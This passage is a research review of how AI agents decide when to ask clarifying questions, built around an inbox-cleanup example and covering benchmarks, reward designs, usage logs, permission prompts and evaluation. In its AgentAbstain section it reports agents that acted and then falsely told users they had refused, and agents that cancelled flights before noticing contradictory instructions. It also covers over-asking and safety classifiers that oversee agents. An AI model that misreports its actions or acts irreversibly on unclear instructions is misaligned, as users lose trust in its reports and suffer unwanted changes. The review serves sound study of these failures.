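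A model that solves over three quarters of these tasks must be asking about most of the gaps, unless it has become good at guessing the answers. Trinh and colleagues checked that their reference models almost never succeeded without asking, but those models were weaker. The percentage solved also doesn't show how many needless questions a model asked.

How often an agent asks depends on more than the model. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Dynamics*, ran the benchmark in commercial coding products, some of which discourage or block questions once the agent moves from planning to doing the work. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 asked 0.5 questions per attempt and solved 7% of the tasks. When the researchers told it that it must ask or fail, and forbade it to infer answers from the existing code, it asked 4.7 questions and solved 53%. The same instructions had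 much less effect on Claude Code with Opus 4.7, which asked about one extra question and solved 12%. On its own, the ban on inferring answers helped Claude Code but did little for Codex. So a developer who wants an inbox agent to ask can't assume that an instruction that works in one product will work in another.

### The same task with and without a reason to stop

Telling an agent to ask questions is unlikely to hurt its score on HiL-Bench, because every task there has gaps, but the same agent would annoy users whose requests were already clear. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell when to act and when to hold back. It uses 263 pairs of tasks, and the tasks in each pair differ by a single change to the request, the tools or the data. In one version the agent should go ahead, and in the other it should refuse or ask for clarification. The agent gets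 credit for a pair only if it does the right thing in both versions, so always acting or always refusing scores zero. Deciding at random whether to act scores at most 25%.

Across 17 models, scores ranged from 33.0% for GPT-4o to 59.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, models acted correctly in 80.6% of the cases where they should have acted, but held back in only 59.1% of the cases where they should have held back.

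The benchmark covers eight reasons to hold back, including tool failures and conflicting evidence. Two of them resemble a missing detail and an unclear category. Averaged over the 17 models, agents handled 51% of the pairs correctly when the request lacked a required value, but only 39% when the action itself was ambiguous. The 39% is the closest available figure for the inbox problem, and it isn't far above what an agent acting at random could score. Each reason has only 30 to 39 pairs, so scores for individual models are imprecise.

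Agents were also no more careful when more was at stake. They declined or asked in 63% of the tasks that would change something, such as sending money or deleting a file, and in 62% of those that only called for a report. Based on the value of information, an agent should be much more willing to ask before permanently deleting something than before writing a summary.

In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it carried out the action and then told the user it had refused or needed clarification. When a traveller asked to cancel a flight and rebook, seven models cancelled the flight before they noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Similarly, an agent sorting an inbox might delete the receipts and then ask whether receipts count as promotional. When the reason to stop emerged only during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned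 the relevant information.

The results call for caution because language models wrote the tasks, each model tried each task only once, and GPT-5.4, one of the models under test, judged the replies. However, three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and rated between 94% and 98% of them as well designed. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which all score around 40 on the HiL-Bench leaderboard, about half the leaders' score. Current models may therefore hold back more reliably, but being more capable doesn't by itself mean they will. Between earlier and later releases, Claude models got better at holding back by 13 percentage points and Gemini models by 22, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks and worse at holding back.

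### How late is too late

An agent that asks may still ask too late for the answer to help. To measure this, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, controlled when agents received missing information and gave them no way to ask for it. They removed information from tasks to make 84 incomplete variants, then supplied it at a set point in the run with a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." For comparison, other runs supplied the information at the start or not at all. The experiment included over 6,000 runs with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, plus DeepSeek V3.2 on one of the three benchmarks.

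The researchers distinguished information about the goal (what the user wants produced), the input (where the data is), constraints (rules and thresholds) and context. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, by how far into the run the information arrived. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code.

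| Benchmark and missing information | Never supplied | From the start | At 10% of the run | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 40% | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 33% | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 46% | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 63% | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% |
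| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 56% | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% |

The best-known result, in the top row, is that information about the goal was almost as useful at 10% of the run as at the start, lost most of its value by 30%, and was worthless by 70%. Information about inputs kept some of its value until about halfway. Gulati and colleagues conclude that an agent should confirm the goal within its first few actions, and that asking for any kind of clarification after the midpoint is worse than never asking.

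The paper's own figures don't support so general a rule. On SWE-Bench Pro, every kind of information in the table still helped at 90%, presumably because an agent can rewrite code it has already written. On the third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, information about the goal made no clear difference at any point, because agents failed most tasks even with complete instructions. The sharp drop in the table's top row rests on 18 combinations of task and model, of which 14 succeeded with the information at 10% and nine at 30%. On MCP-Atlas, information about inputs still helped at the halfway point, but the benefit amounts to about one combination in 28.

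The inbox example also doesn't clearly belong to any one row. Whether the user wants to free up storage or stop spending money is information about the goal. Whether receipts count as promotional looks more like a constraint, and there is less evidence on constraints. On MCP-Atlas, agents did no better when given the constraint at the start than without it, so its timing couldn't matter.

The explanation does carry over. Gulati and colleagues reason that a clarification loses value as the agent takes irreversible actions that depend on the missing information. If the agent has permanently deleted 30 of the 40 receipts by the time the user says to keep them, the answer saves only ten. At the earlier penalty of 20 for each wanted email lost, that is a loss of 600 out of a possible 800. If the agent has only moved the receipts to a recoverable folder, it can still restore them all after the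 same late answer.

An inbox agent has to ask its questions before it first deletes something, however much of the run has gone by. It could spend 90% of its time reading and sorting, ask, and then delete. An experiment within HiL-Bench suggests that some reading beforehand is necessary. When Claude Opus 4.6 could ask questions but couldn't look at the database, it asked about only 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could look. An agent that asks before opening any emails won't know that half the receipts carry advertising. On TheAgentCompany, none of the actions in the first tenth of a run turned out to be wasted when the missing information arrived, since opening a browser or finding a page is useful whatever the user wants.

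Gulati and colleagues also let three of the models decide when to ask. Each model ran 100 sessions on incomplete tasks from TheAgentCompany. In the prompt, the researchers warned the models that the task might lack critical information and told them to ask for it.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the run |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the run |
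| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | none asked |

An agent that first asks halfway through may well have already started deleting. But the sessions don't show that these questions came too late to be useful, since they used the benchmark on which timing mattered least. Gulati and colleagues also call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". This is odd, because the model asked in about half of the tasks and all of them lacked something, though agents could complete some of them anyway. The models are several releases old. HiL-Bench's leaderboard suggests that their successors ask more often or more accurately, but it doesn't record how early they ask.

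### Rewarding useful questions

Ordinary training may do little to teach a model to ask, because it rewards good answers, which a model can often reach by guessing. Several 2026 methods therefore reward questions directly. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, describe a method called CIGAsk. One of their examples is the question "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", about a financial table with figures for 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for "more context", received a rephrased version of the question, and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019, and gave the correct figure.

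To reward the better question, CIGAsk measures how much the user's reply raises the likelihood of the correct answer. A frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change, calculates the probability of the correct answer *y*\* twice, once with the reply in the conversation and once with the reply deleted:

$$\text{gain}=\log P(y^*\mid\text{with the reply})-\log P(y^*\mid\text{without the reply})$$

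If the reply "2019" raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. A reply that only repeats the original question has a gain of about zero. CIGAsk multiplies the gain by 0.3 and adds it to the reward, so asking "Which period?" would add about 0.42. The correctness of the final answer contributes at most 1.

The gain teaches the model how to ask but gives it little reason to start. Before this stage of training the model never asked anything, and a question that it doesn't try can't earn a reward. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus at the end of each conversation, based on a label that records whether the request was ambiguous:

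| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| **Ambiguous request** | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| **Clear request** | −0.3 | 0 |

To see what each part contributes, Li, Wu and Meng trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model without one or both parts, and tested those versions on 1,952 questions about financial reports.

| Version | Answer score (0–1) | Asks when the request is ambiguous | Asks when it is clear |
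|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| Without the bonus | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| Without the gain | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| Without either | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |

The model asks too rarely without the bonus. If the gain is removed instead, it asks nearly as often but makes worse use of its questions. It also matters that a frozen copy calculates the gains. When the model in training calculated its own, it asked questions on only 23% of ambiguous requests and its answer score fell to 0.607, probably because the measure of gain kept changing as the model did.

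The full method seems to ask too many questions. Only 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so out of 1,000 requests it would query roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. About 60% of its questions would be unnecessary. The method doesn't always ask this much. A different model given the same training, Gemma-2-9B, queried 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones, which would be about 130 useful questions and 26 needless ones per 1,000 requests.

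Unreliable answers during training can discourage a model from asking questions. GPT-4o simulated the user in the main experiment. When a much smaller model replaced it, the replies often didn't match what the user was supposed to mean, and only one of the eight cases checked was right. Useful questions then brought little reward, and the trained model asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests. In the same way, an inbox agent that learned from users who waver over charity newsletters might learn not to ask about them.

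Applying CIGAsk to the inbox would require a correct result to compare against, in this case the user's own sorting of their messages, and each request labeled as ambiguous or not. Li, Wu and Meng tested it on models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered questions, so no mistake destroyed anything.

### How a reward sets the number of questions

Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on HiL-Bench's tasks. They gave it a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. After training, the model asked more accurately and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, which gives some reason to hope the habit will extend to email.

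But with those figures, an agent can gain by asking speculative questions. In a task with four gaps, finding one adds 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, or 0.55 in all, while a miss subtracts 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of hitting a gap is above about 15%. That may be sensible for tasks that fail if a single gap stays open, but a user clearing an inbox would probably object if five questions out of six were pointless.

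Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, leave the agent unchanged and train a separate model, the clarifier, to monitor it. After each tool use, the clarifier either asks the user a question or stays silent. Its reward for a question is the increase in the average log-probability of a written statement of the user's goal, much like the gain in CIGAsk. Silence earns zero, and there is no penalty for taking the user's time, so any question expected to help at all scores better than silence.

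The clarifier could earn rewards for vague questions if the simulated user revealed its goal in reply to them, so Deng and colleagues trained it with a strict user that gave information only in reply to specific, relevant questions. In their test on shopping and airline tasks, training reduced a small clarifier's questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task and raised the agent's success rate from 14.9% to 17.8%. Rewarding questions that another language model judged to be well put lowered the success rate to 13.2%. Across five different agents, the trained clarifier raised success by 3.7% on average and added 0.3 steps. The airline set has only 50 tasks, so a gain of three percentage points there amounts to one or two tasks.

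Deng and colleagues' design has a drawback for irreversible actions, because the clarifier intervenes after a tool has run. This timing is fine for an action like listing the inbox, but it is too late to stop the tool from emptying it.

None of these rewards depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. CIGAsk subtracts 0.3 whenever an agent fails to ask about an ambiguous request, whether the guess would misfile a flyer or destroy a proof of purchase. This training gives an agent no incentive to ask more readily before a deletion, and agents in AgentAbstain did not ask more readily in such cases. A developer could scale the penalty to the harm each mistake would do, but somebody would have to specify how harmful each one is.

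### Asking when stated doubt passes a threshold

Some developers use commercial models that they can't train. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) uses a prompt instead. At each step, the model writes down how incomplete the request seems, from 0 to 1, and separately how confident it is in its next action. If the first number is 0.5 or more, the model asks the user for clarification. Separating the two is sensible because an agent may be unsure of an action either because the work is hard or because the request is vague, and the user can help only when the request is vague.

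Matsnev tested the prompt on simulated household chores and online shopping, with half of the requests made incomplete. On a measure that combines precision and recall as Ask-F1 does, the prompt scored 73% higher on the chores than a prompt for a single confidence figure. But the right threshold varied widely between models. The table shows the share of incomplete chores each model asked about.

| Model | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 |
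|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 62% | 48% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 98% | 93% | 98% |
| GLM-4.7 | 64% | 61% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 82% | 74% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 73% | 50% |

At a threshold of 0.75, GPT-5.1 almost stops asking, while DeepSeek asks about nearly everything that is incomplete and asks fewer needless questions than at lower thresholds. A stated doubt of 0.6 evidently means different things from different models, so a developer who switches models has to set the threshold again. The extra writing also seems to take some attention away from the task, as average success fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.0% with this one.

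Dong and colleagues' agent also relies on a model's self-reported figures, but it weighs them against the harm a mistake would do and the burden of asking. Matsnev's threshold ignores both, so it treats a vague request to delete files the same as a vague request to list them. It is cheaper to run, though, because it needs no extra calls to the model.

The shopping tasks were harder for nearly every model, and they are more like the inbox example. An incomplete chore, such as "put a mug somewhere", is obviously missing a detail, but a shopping request that has lost a word like "black" or "leather" still reads as a complete request for a shirt. GPT-5.1 asked about 48% of the incomplete chores but only about 11% of the incomplete shopping requests, and most of its questions in the shopping test concerned requests that were complete. "Delete the promotional emails" also looks complete, so an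 agent may report little doubt and carry on.

A developer can reduce this risk by tying the question to the action. Liu and colleagues describe a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian for a checkpoint that blocks a tool call when the instructions leave something unspecified, and sends the agent back to ask. The system still needs a way to detect the omission, but for an inbox it could use a crude rule that holds every permanent deletion until the user has decided on at least one message of that kind. The agent would then ask about the clothes shop's sale, which few users need it to do, but it would also ask about the 40 receipts before deleting them.

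## Records of use: how often assistants ask and what interruptions cost

An agent that won't permanently delete a message until the user has ruled on one of that kind will ask a lot of questions. Records of real use can show part of how busy people respond to those questions, which benchmarks can't. The most detailed records come from coding agents, which work alone for long stretches and stop to consult the person who set the task. Findings from these records apply only partly to agents that manage an inbox.

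### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers its coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 to early 2026. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification more often as tasks became harder, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted Claude more on harder tasks, but the increase was slower than for Claude's questions.

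Secondary accounts disagree about what "more than twice as often" compares. According to a summary of Anthropic's findings reposted by CFA UK, a body for investment professionals, Claude asks more than twice as often as people interrupt on the most complex tasks. *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Cosmic, puts those rates at 16.4% and 7.1% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. The other comparison is between how often Claude asks on the most complex tasks and how often it asks on the simplest. Both comparisons can be true. If they are, and Cosmic's 16.4% is right, Claude asked in fewer than 8.2% of turns on the simplest tasks.

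Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and for the stops in 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic data | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
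| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Asking what "promotional" covers would fall under the 13%. Some of the choices between approaches may also concern what the user meant, but requests for passwords and approval don't. So an agent can stop often and still do little to find out what its user wants.

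The records can't show whether Claude's questions were needed. If a user answers "keep the receipts", for example, the log doesn't show whether Claude would have kept them anyway. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks.

Questions the agent failed to ask are harder still to find. Some of the interruptions that supplied context or corrections presumably answered a question Claude should have asked, but they reveal only the mistakes that people noticed while Claude was working. A programmer may see a test fail within minutes, whereas the inbox user may not notice a missing receipt until they need it to return faulty shoes.

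Experienced users approved more of Claude's actions automatically but also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from checking each step to watching the work and intervening. Among its own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. These figures don't show that one change caused the other.

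### One person, several agents

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Deciding whether receipts count as promotional is a planning decision. Each user message led to about ten actions on average, so an agent that misunderstands a word can repeat the mistake several times before the user writes again.

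Some people now supervise several agents at once, each of which may need an answer. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) measured how many agents people ran at the same time in OpenAI's Codex during the week before June 11, 2026. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran more than one at a time. Inside OpenAI, only 10.7% of users kept to one, and 28.6% ran at least five at once. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and know the tools unusually well, so their figures reflect heavy use rather than typical use.

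Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour Anthropic employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck, and describe employees building tools to monitor their agents.

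The most quoted figure from this study is 80%, but reports differ on what it measures. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, describes it as the share of session delays that result from agents waiting for a person. A Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), describes it as the share of session time that agents spend waiting. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reports that agents spend more time waiting than working, which fits the Korean version better.

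On either reading, the 80% includes agents that have finished their work and are waiting for a person to give them a new task, so it doesn't measure only the delay from clarifying questions. Hochstein adds that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. In the inbox example, an agent can wait all weekend for an answer about receipts without harming anyone, as long as the user doesn't need the storage space before Monday.

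### What a question costs the person

The calculation that charged 0.3 for each question combined several burdens, and they don't all grow at the same rate.

Answering the question is often the smallest part of an interruption. In Agile Modeling, people labelled images in under two seconds each, and students in Koriat and Sorka's study took about four to six seconds to decide whether something belonged to a category. At six seconds each, ten label questions take a minute. Emails usually take longer to read, though, and a user who has moved on to something else must first remember what they asked the agent to do.

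Measuring only completion time can also make interruptions look helpful when they add stress. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) interrupted people who were answering emails in a laboratory. The interrupted group finished sooner, with no loss of quality, but reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. It made no difference whether the interruption concerned the same subject as the work.

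In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey found that the timing of an interruption affected people's emotional state and how favourably they judged the interrupting system. They interrupted people at different points in a task, chosen by how much mental effort each point was likely to demand. An inbox agent can't easily tell when its user is concentrating, but it can save a question about receipts until the user next opens their email.

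People also answer less carefully as questions accumulate. Survey researchers call this satisficing, or giving answers just good enough to move on. Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality in a Web Survey*, varied the order of questions and found that people answered later ones faster, more briefly and more uniformly. Uniform answers are especially risky when an assistant is asking what to delete. A user who has said "yes, delete" to eight shop emails may say it again to the ninth even though it is a receipt.

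Users may also have to disclose private information to answer a question. If the agent asks why the user keeps mail from a hospice, an honest answer may reveal that a relative is dying. The company running the agent may store the reply, and an agent with a memory may bring it up later. Records of response times and approval rates don't measure this burden. The agent can reduce it by asking only whether to keep the messages, since it can follow the answer without knowing the reason.

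Finally, the user may not have an answer to the agent's question. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), Bishop, Oldendick and colleagues asked Americans about a "Public Affairs Act" that didn't exist. About a third offered an opinion, but far fewer did when interviewers first asked whether they had one. A user may similarly give a view on charity mail just because the agent asked. An inbox agent can offer "no view, leave them alone" as a normal answer, so the user doesn't have to invent a policy.

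### Permission prompts

An agent uses a question about meaning to find out what the user wants, such as whether receipts count as promotional. It uses a permission prompt to find out whether it may take a particular step, such as running a command or deleting 40 messages. The user can answer "yes" to both, but the two answers aren't equally informative.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. A careful reviewer would approve the same share if 97% of the commands were harmless, so the rate doesn't prove that users approve prompts without reading them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they engage more when judging a whole approach, although plans may also give them more to object to.

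In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers worked in a test environment, so they risked less than they would have with their own code. People who reached 50 prompts may also have been quicker to approve from the start. And Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most prompts with its classifier. Even so, a refusal rate this low for an obviously dangerous command is strong evidence that frequent prompts are poor protection.

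The same behaviour would make an approval almost worthless as evidence about a category. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the user considers receipts promotional, and displays "Delete 40 messages?" If the user always approves a correct deletion and approves a mistaken one as often as the testers did, a "yes" raises the probability only to about 22%. By comparison, a "yes" to a direct question about receipts with 10% answer noise raises it to 69%. (The testers judged commands, so this is an illustration of the problem, not an estimate for email.)

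Claude Code's auto mode reduces permission prompts by running a classifier before each tool call. The classifier allows actions that appear safe and blocks those that appear irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

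In a sample of sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Sessions weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences in users or tasks may explain part of the gap.

Almost nobody wants to wipe a database, so a classifier can flag a command that would do it. It can't tell whether a particular user considers shoe-shop receipts promotional unless it has evidence the agent lacks. Developers can therefore automate many permission decisions, but an inbox agent still has to ask what the user means by "promotional". The user may answer more carefully if they haven't just clicked through 50 other prompts.

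### Ways to reduce the burden

The agent can group its questions so that it interrupts the user once. Grouping adds no questions when the answers don't affect one another, as with receipts, the charity's newsletter and the dentist's offer. It is less efficient when each answer determines the best next question. In the sorted inbox, ten questions asked one at a time locate the cut-off exactly. If the agent instead asks about ten evenly spaced emails at once, 91 possible positions remain. A second group of ten reduces these to at most nine. The user answers 20 questions instead of ten, but the agent interrupts them only twice.

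Agents that share a user can also group their questions. Wang and colleagues recommend managing all the questions in one place, and note that people often check in and answer several in one session. Better displays may help with this. In a test of *ParallelPilot* (2026), an interface for supervising parallel coding agents, the average number of agents people felt comfortable supervising rose from 2.6 to 4.0. This measures confidence and doesn't show that they supervised the extra agents well.

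An agent can save the user from composing an answer by offering a default, such as "I'll keep the receipts unless you tell me to delete them." But silence may mean that the user agrees, is busy or never saw the message, so the default should be the choice that does the least harm if the message goes unread. An agent that says "I'll delete the receipts unless you object" is again relying on a permission prompt, and the evidence on such prompts is discouraging.

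The agent can also continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. While its question about receipts is pending, it can sort the remaining mail and move the clothes shop's announcements to a recoverable folder. In theory this is a good approach, since the user's delay then holds up less work. Anthropic's records also suggest that agents can often do this safely, because only 0.8% of the actions in its February analysis of business and developer use appeared irreversible. That figure comes from Claude's own classifications, and the share would be much higher for an inbox agent that permanently deletes mail.

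Remembering a user's answers could prevent the most repeated questions when they concern a standing instruction. Users already store a good deal of guidance for agents. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of weekly Codex users who used "skills" (reusable instructions or tools) rose from 5.4% on March 1, 2026 to 26.6% on June 11. Some skills encode a user's or team's preferences, but others are ready-made functions such as image generation. The increase shows that people want reusable instructions, but not how many questions those instructions prevented or how often an old one led to a mistake.

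Permission settings show how a remembered answer can become too broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule to allow certain commands. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice is close to allowing anything. Auto mode ignores such rules while it runs.

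An inbox agent could make the same mistake if it turned "delete this shop's receipt" into "delete all receipts". It should store the user's answer with its scope and the original example, such as "delete marketing emails from this shop, but not receipts". The user can then correct the rule, and the agent can ask again when a message doesn't clearly fit it. Because users' criteria can drift, the agent should also occasionally check an old rule before using it to delete something important.

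### What developers tell their models

Developers' published guidance generally favours proceeding when a reasonable guess is safe. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that an agent with incomplete instructions should fill in the details while carefully controlling real-world side effects. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, and made faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Under the revised guidance, instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. An agent cleaning up an inbox therefore has reason to look beyond the word "promotional" to why the user wants the clean-up, but it should not replace the user's request with its own idea of a tidy inbox.

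Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says the model should seek clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Because stopping can waste a lot of time during long tasks, it suggests that Claude find ways to ask while continuing to work, or make choices that are clear and reversible. It recommends special caution before destructive actions, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

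This is close to the result of the value-of-information calculations, but it leaves the model to judge how disruptive a question would be and how bad a mistake would be. Training may also fail to produce the behaviour in the guidance. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks, yet in AgentAbstain, models were hardly more cautious about actions that would change something than about writing a report. A developer who wants an inbox agent to stop before deleting receipts should therefore also build that stop into the delete tool.

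## How to evaluate a system that asks

A developer who has built that stop must still check whether the agent deletes the right emails and whether its questions helped. Lawyers have already run a similar test. In American lawsuits, one side can demand all the other side's documents on a subject, and firms compete to find them. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues) describes a contest in which eleven teams searched 569,034 emails from the energy company Enron. There were seven categories, including one for fantasy football and gambling on football, and a single lawyer decided what belonged in each. Each team could question that lawyer for up to ten hours, then had to classify every message. A test of the inbox agent can copy most of this design, with the user in the lawyer's place.

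### Labels the agent hasn't influenced

Evaluators should score the agent against the user's own labels on held-out emails, which the agent may sort but not ask about. If it could ask about those emails, it would get them right by repeating the user's answers, and its score wouldn't show how well it handles the rest of the inbox.

The user should label these emails without seeing any system's labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations by theme, and showed some of those people suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster, and people mostly adopted them. The models' measured performance was significantly higher when graded against the labels made with suggestions. For the same reason, a user's approval of a preview of 400 deletions is poor evidence that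 the list is right.

Questions may make approval even less informative. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. People who had answered questions were more satisfied, but they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They also accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for the others.

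Some of that extra acceptance was reasonable, because the questions also made the recommendations fit people's preferences better. A comparison within the group that answered questions avoids this problem. These people pointed out 23% of the faults in parts of the decision that a question had covered, and 37% elsewhere. So after the agent asks about receipts, its user may check them less carefully than anything else. Satisfaction and approval are worth recording, but they can't replace independent labels.

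### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose 950 of the 1,000 emails are easy and 50 are borderline, and two agents differ only on the borderline ones.

| | Right on 950 easy emails | Right on 50 borderline emails | Right overall | Average number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 99% | 50% | 96.6% | 34.5 |
| Agent B | 99% | 90% | 98.6% | 14.5 |

Agent A does no better than a coin flip on borderline emails, the only ones that need a question, yet its overall score is within two points of agent B's. A random sample of 100 emails would contain about five borderline ones, and B would get only two more of them right on average, a difference that chance could easily hide. With 50 easy and 50 borderline emails in the sample, A scores 74.5% and B scores 94.5%. To estimate the loss over the whole inbox, the evaluator then counts each easy email 19 times.

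Hedin and colleagues found doubtful messages by looking where the teams disagreed. For one category, the messages that at least one team had selected made up 1.1% of the collection but 29% of the sample. The other 71% of the sample came from messages that no team had selected, because all the teams could have missed the same messages. For the inbox, several language models could sort the emails without asking anything, and the evaluator could sample heavily where they differ and lightly where they agree. This finds emails that are hard for models, while long pauses and changed answers help identify those that are hard for the user.

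Accuracy on borderline emails still counts both kinds of mistake equally. Under the earlier penalties (20 for deleting a wanted email, 1 for keeping a promotional one), agent A's loss is 34.5 if its errors are all promotional emails it kept. If agent B deletes just two wanted emails and its other errors are promotional emails it kept, its loss is 52.5, which is higher than A's even though B is more accurate. An evaluator should report this loss and the number of wanted emails deleted, so that readers can apply a penalty other than 20.

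### What to compare the agent with

An agent that asks nothing is the most important baseline, because questions can help only if users differ in ways the agent can't guess. Li and colleagues checked this by measuring how much their participants disagreed. Answers to each test question had an average entropy of 0.77 bits, about the same as when 77% of people give the same answer.

Without this baseline, a mediocre system can appear to have learned about its user. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave a language model a person's answers to over 500 questions and had it predict that person's answers in new studies. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.748. The same model scored 0.734 with no information about the person, and random answers scored 0.629.

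Comparing the system with an agent that asks about random emails shows how much of the benefit comes from choosing questions well, since any answers may help. A rule the user writes is a harder baseline, because prompting did best in the comment-filter experiment by Wang and colleagues. The evaluator should also include an agent that deletes nothing, which would have beaten the classifiers from Agile Deliberation under these penalties.

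Every method should have the same limit on the user's time, including time spent reading questions or writing the rule, but methods need not use all of it. In the Enron contest, 20 of the 24 entries used less than half of the lawyer time available to them. The evaluator should record how much time each method used and how many times it interrupted the user.

### When the user's labels disagree

Suppose the user labels the same emails twice and the two sets of labels agree 90% of the time. If errors are independent and equally likely, the earlier formula for answer noise gives the error rate ε of each set:

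$$2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)=0.10,\qquad \varepsilon\approx 0.053$$

A perfect agent, which always matches the judgement the user would give on reflection, would therefore score about 94.7% against either set. The 90% isn't a ceiling, because it contains the errors of both sets. The evaluator can convert an agent's score *s* into an estimate of its true accuracy:

$$\text{true accuracy}=\frac{s-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

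An agent that scores 90% would then have a true accuracy of about 94.7%, the same as one of the user's own labellings.

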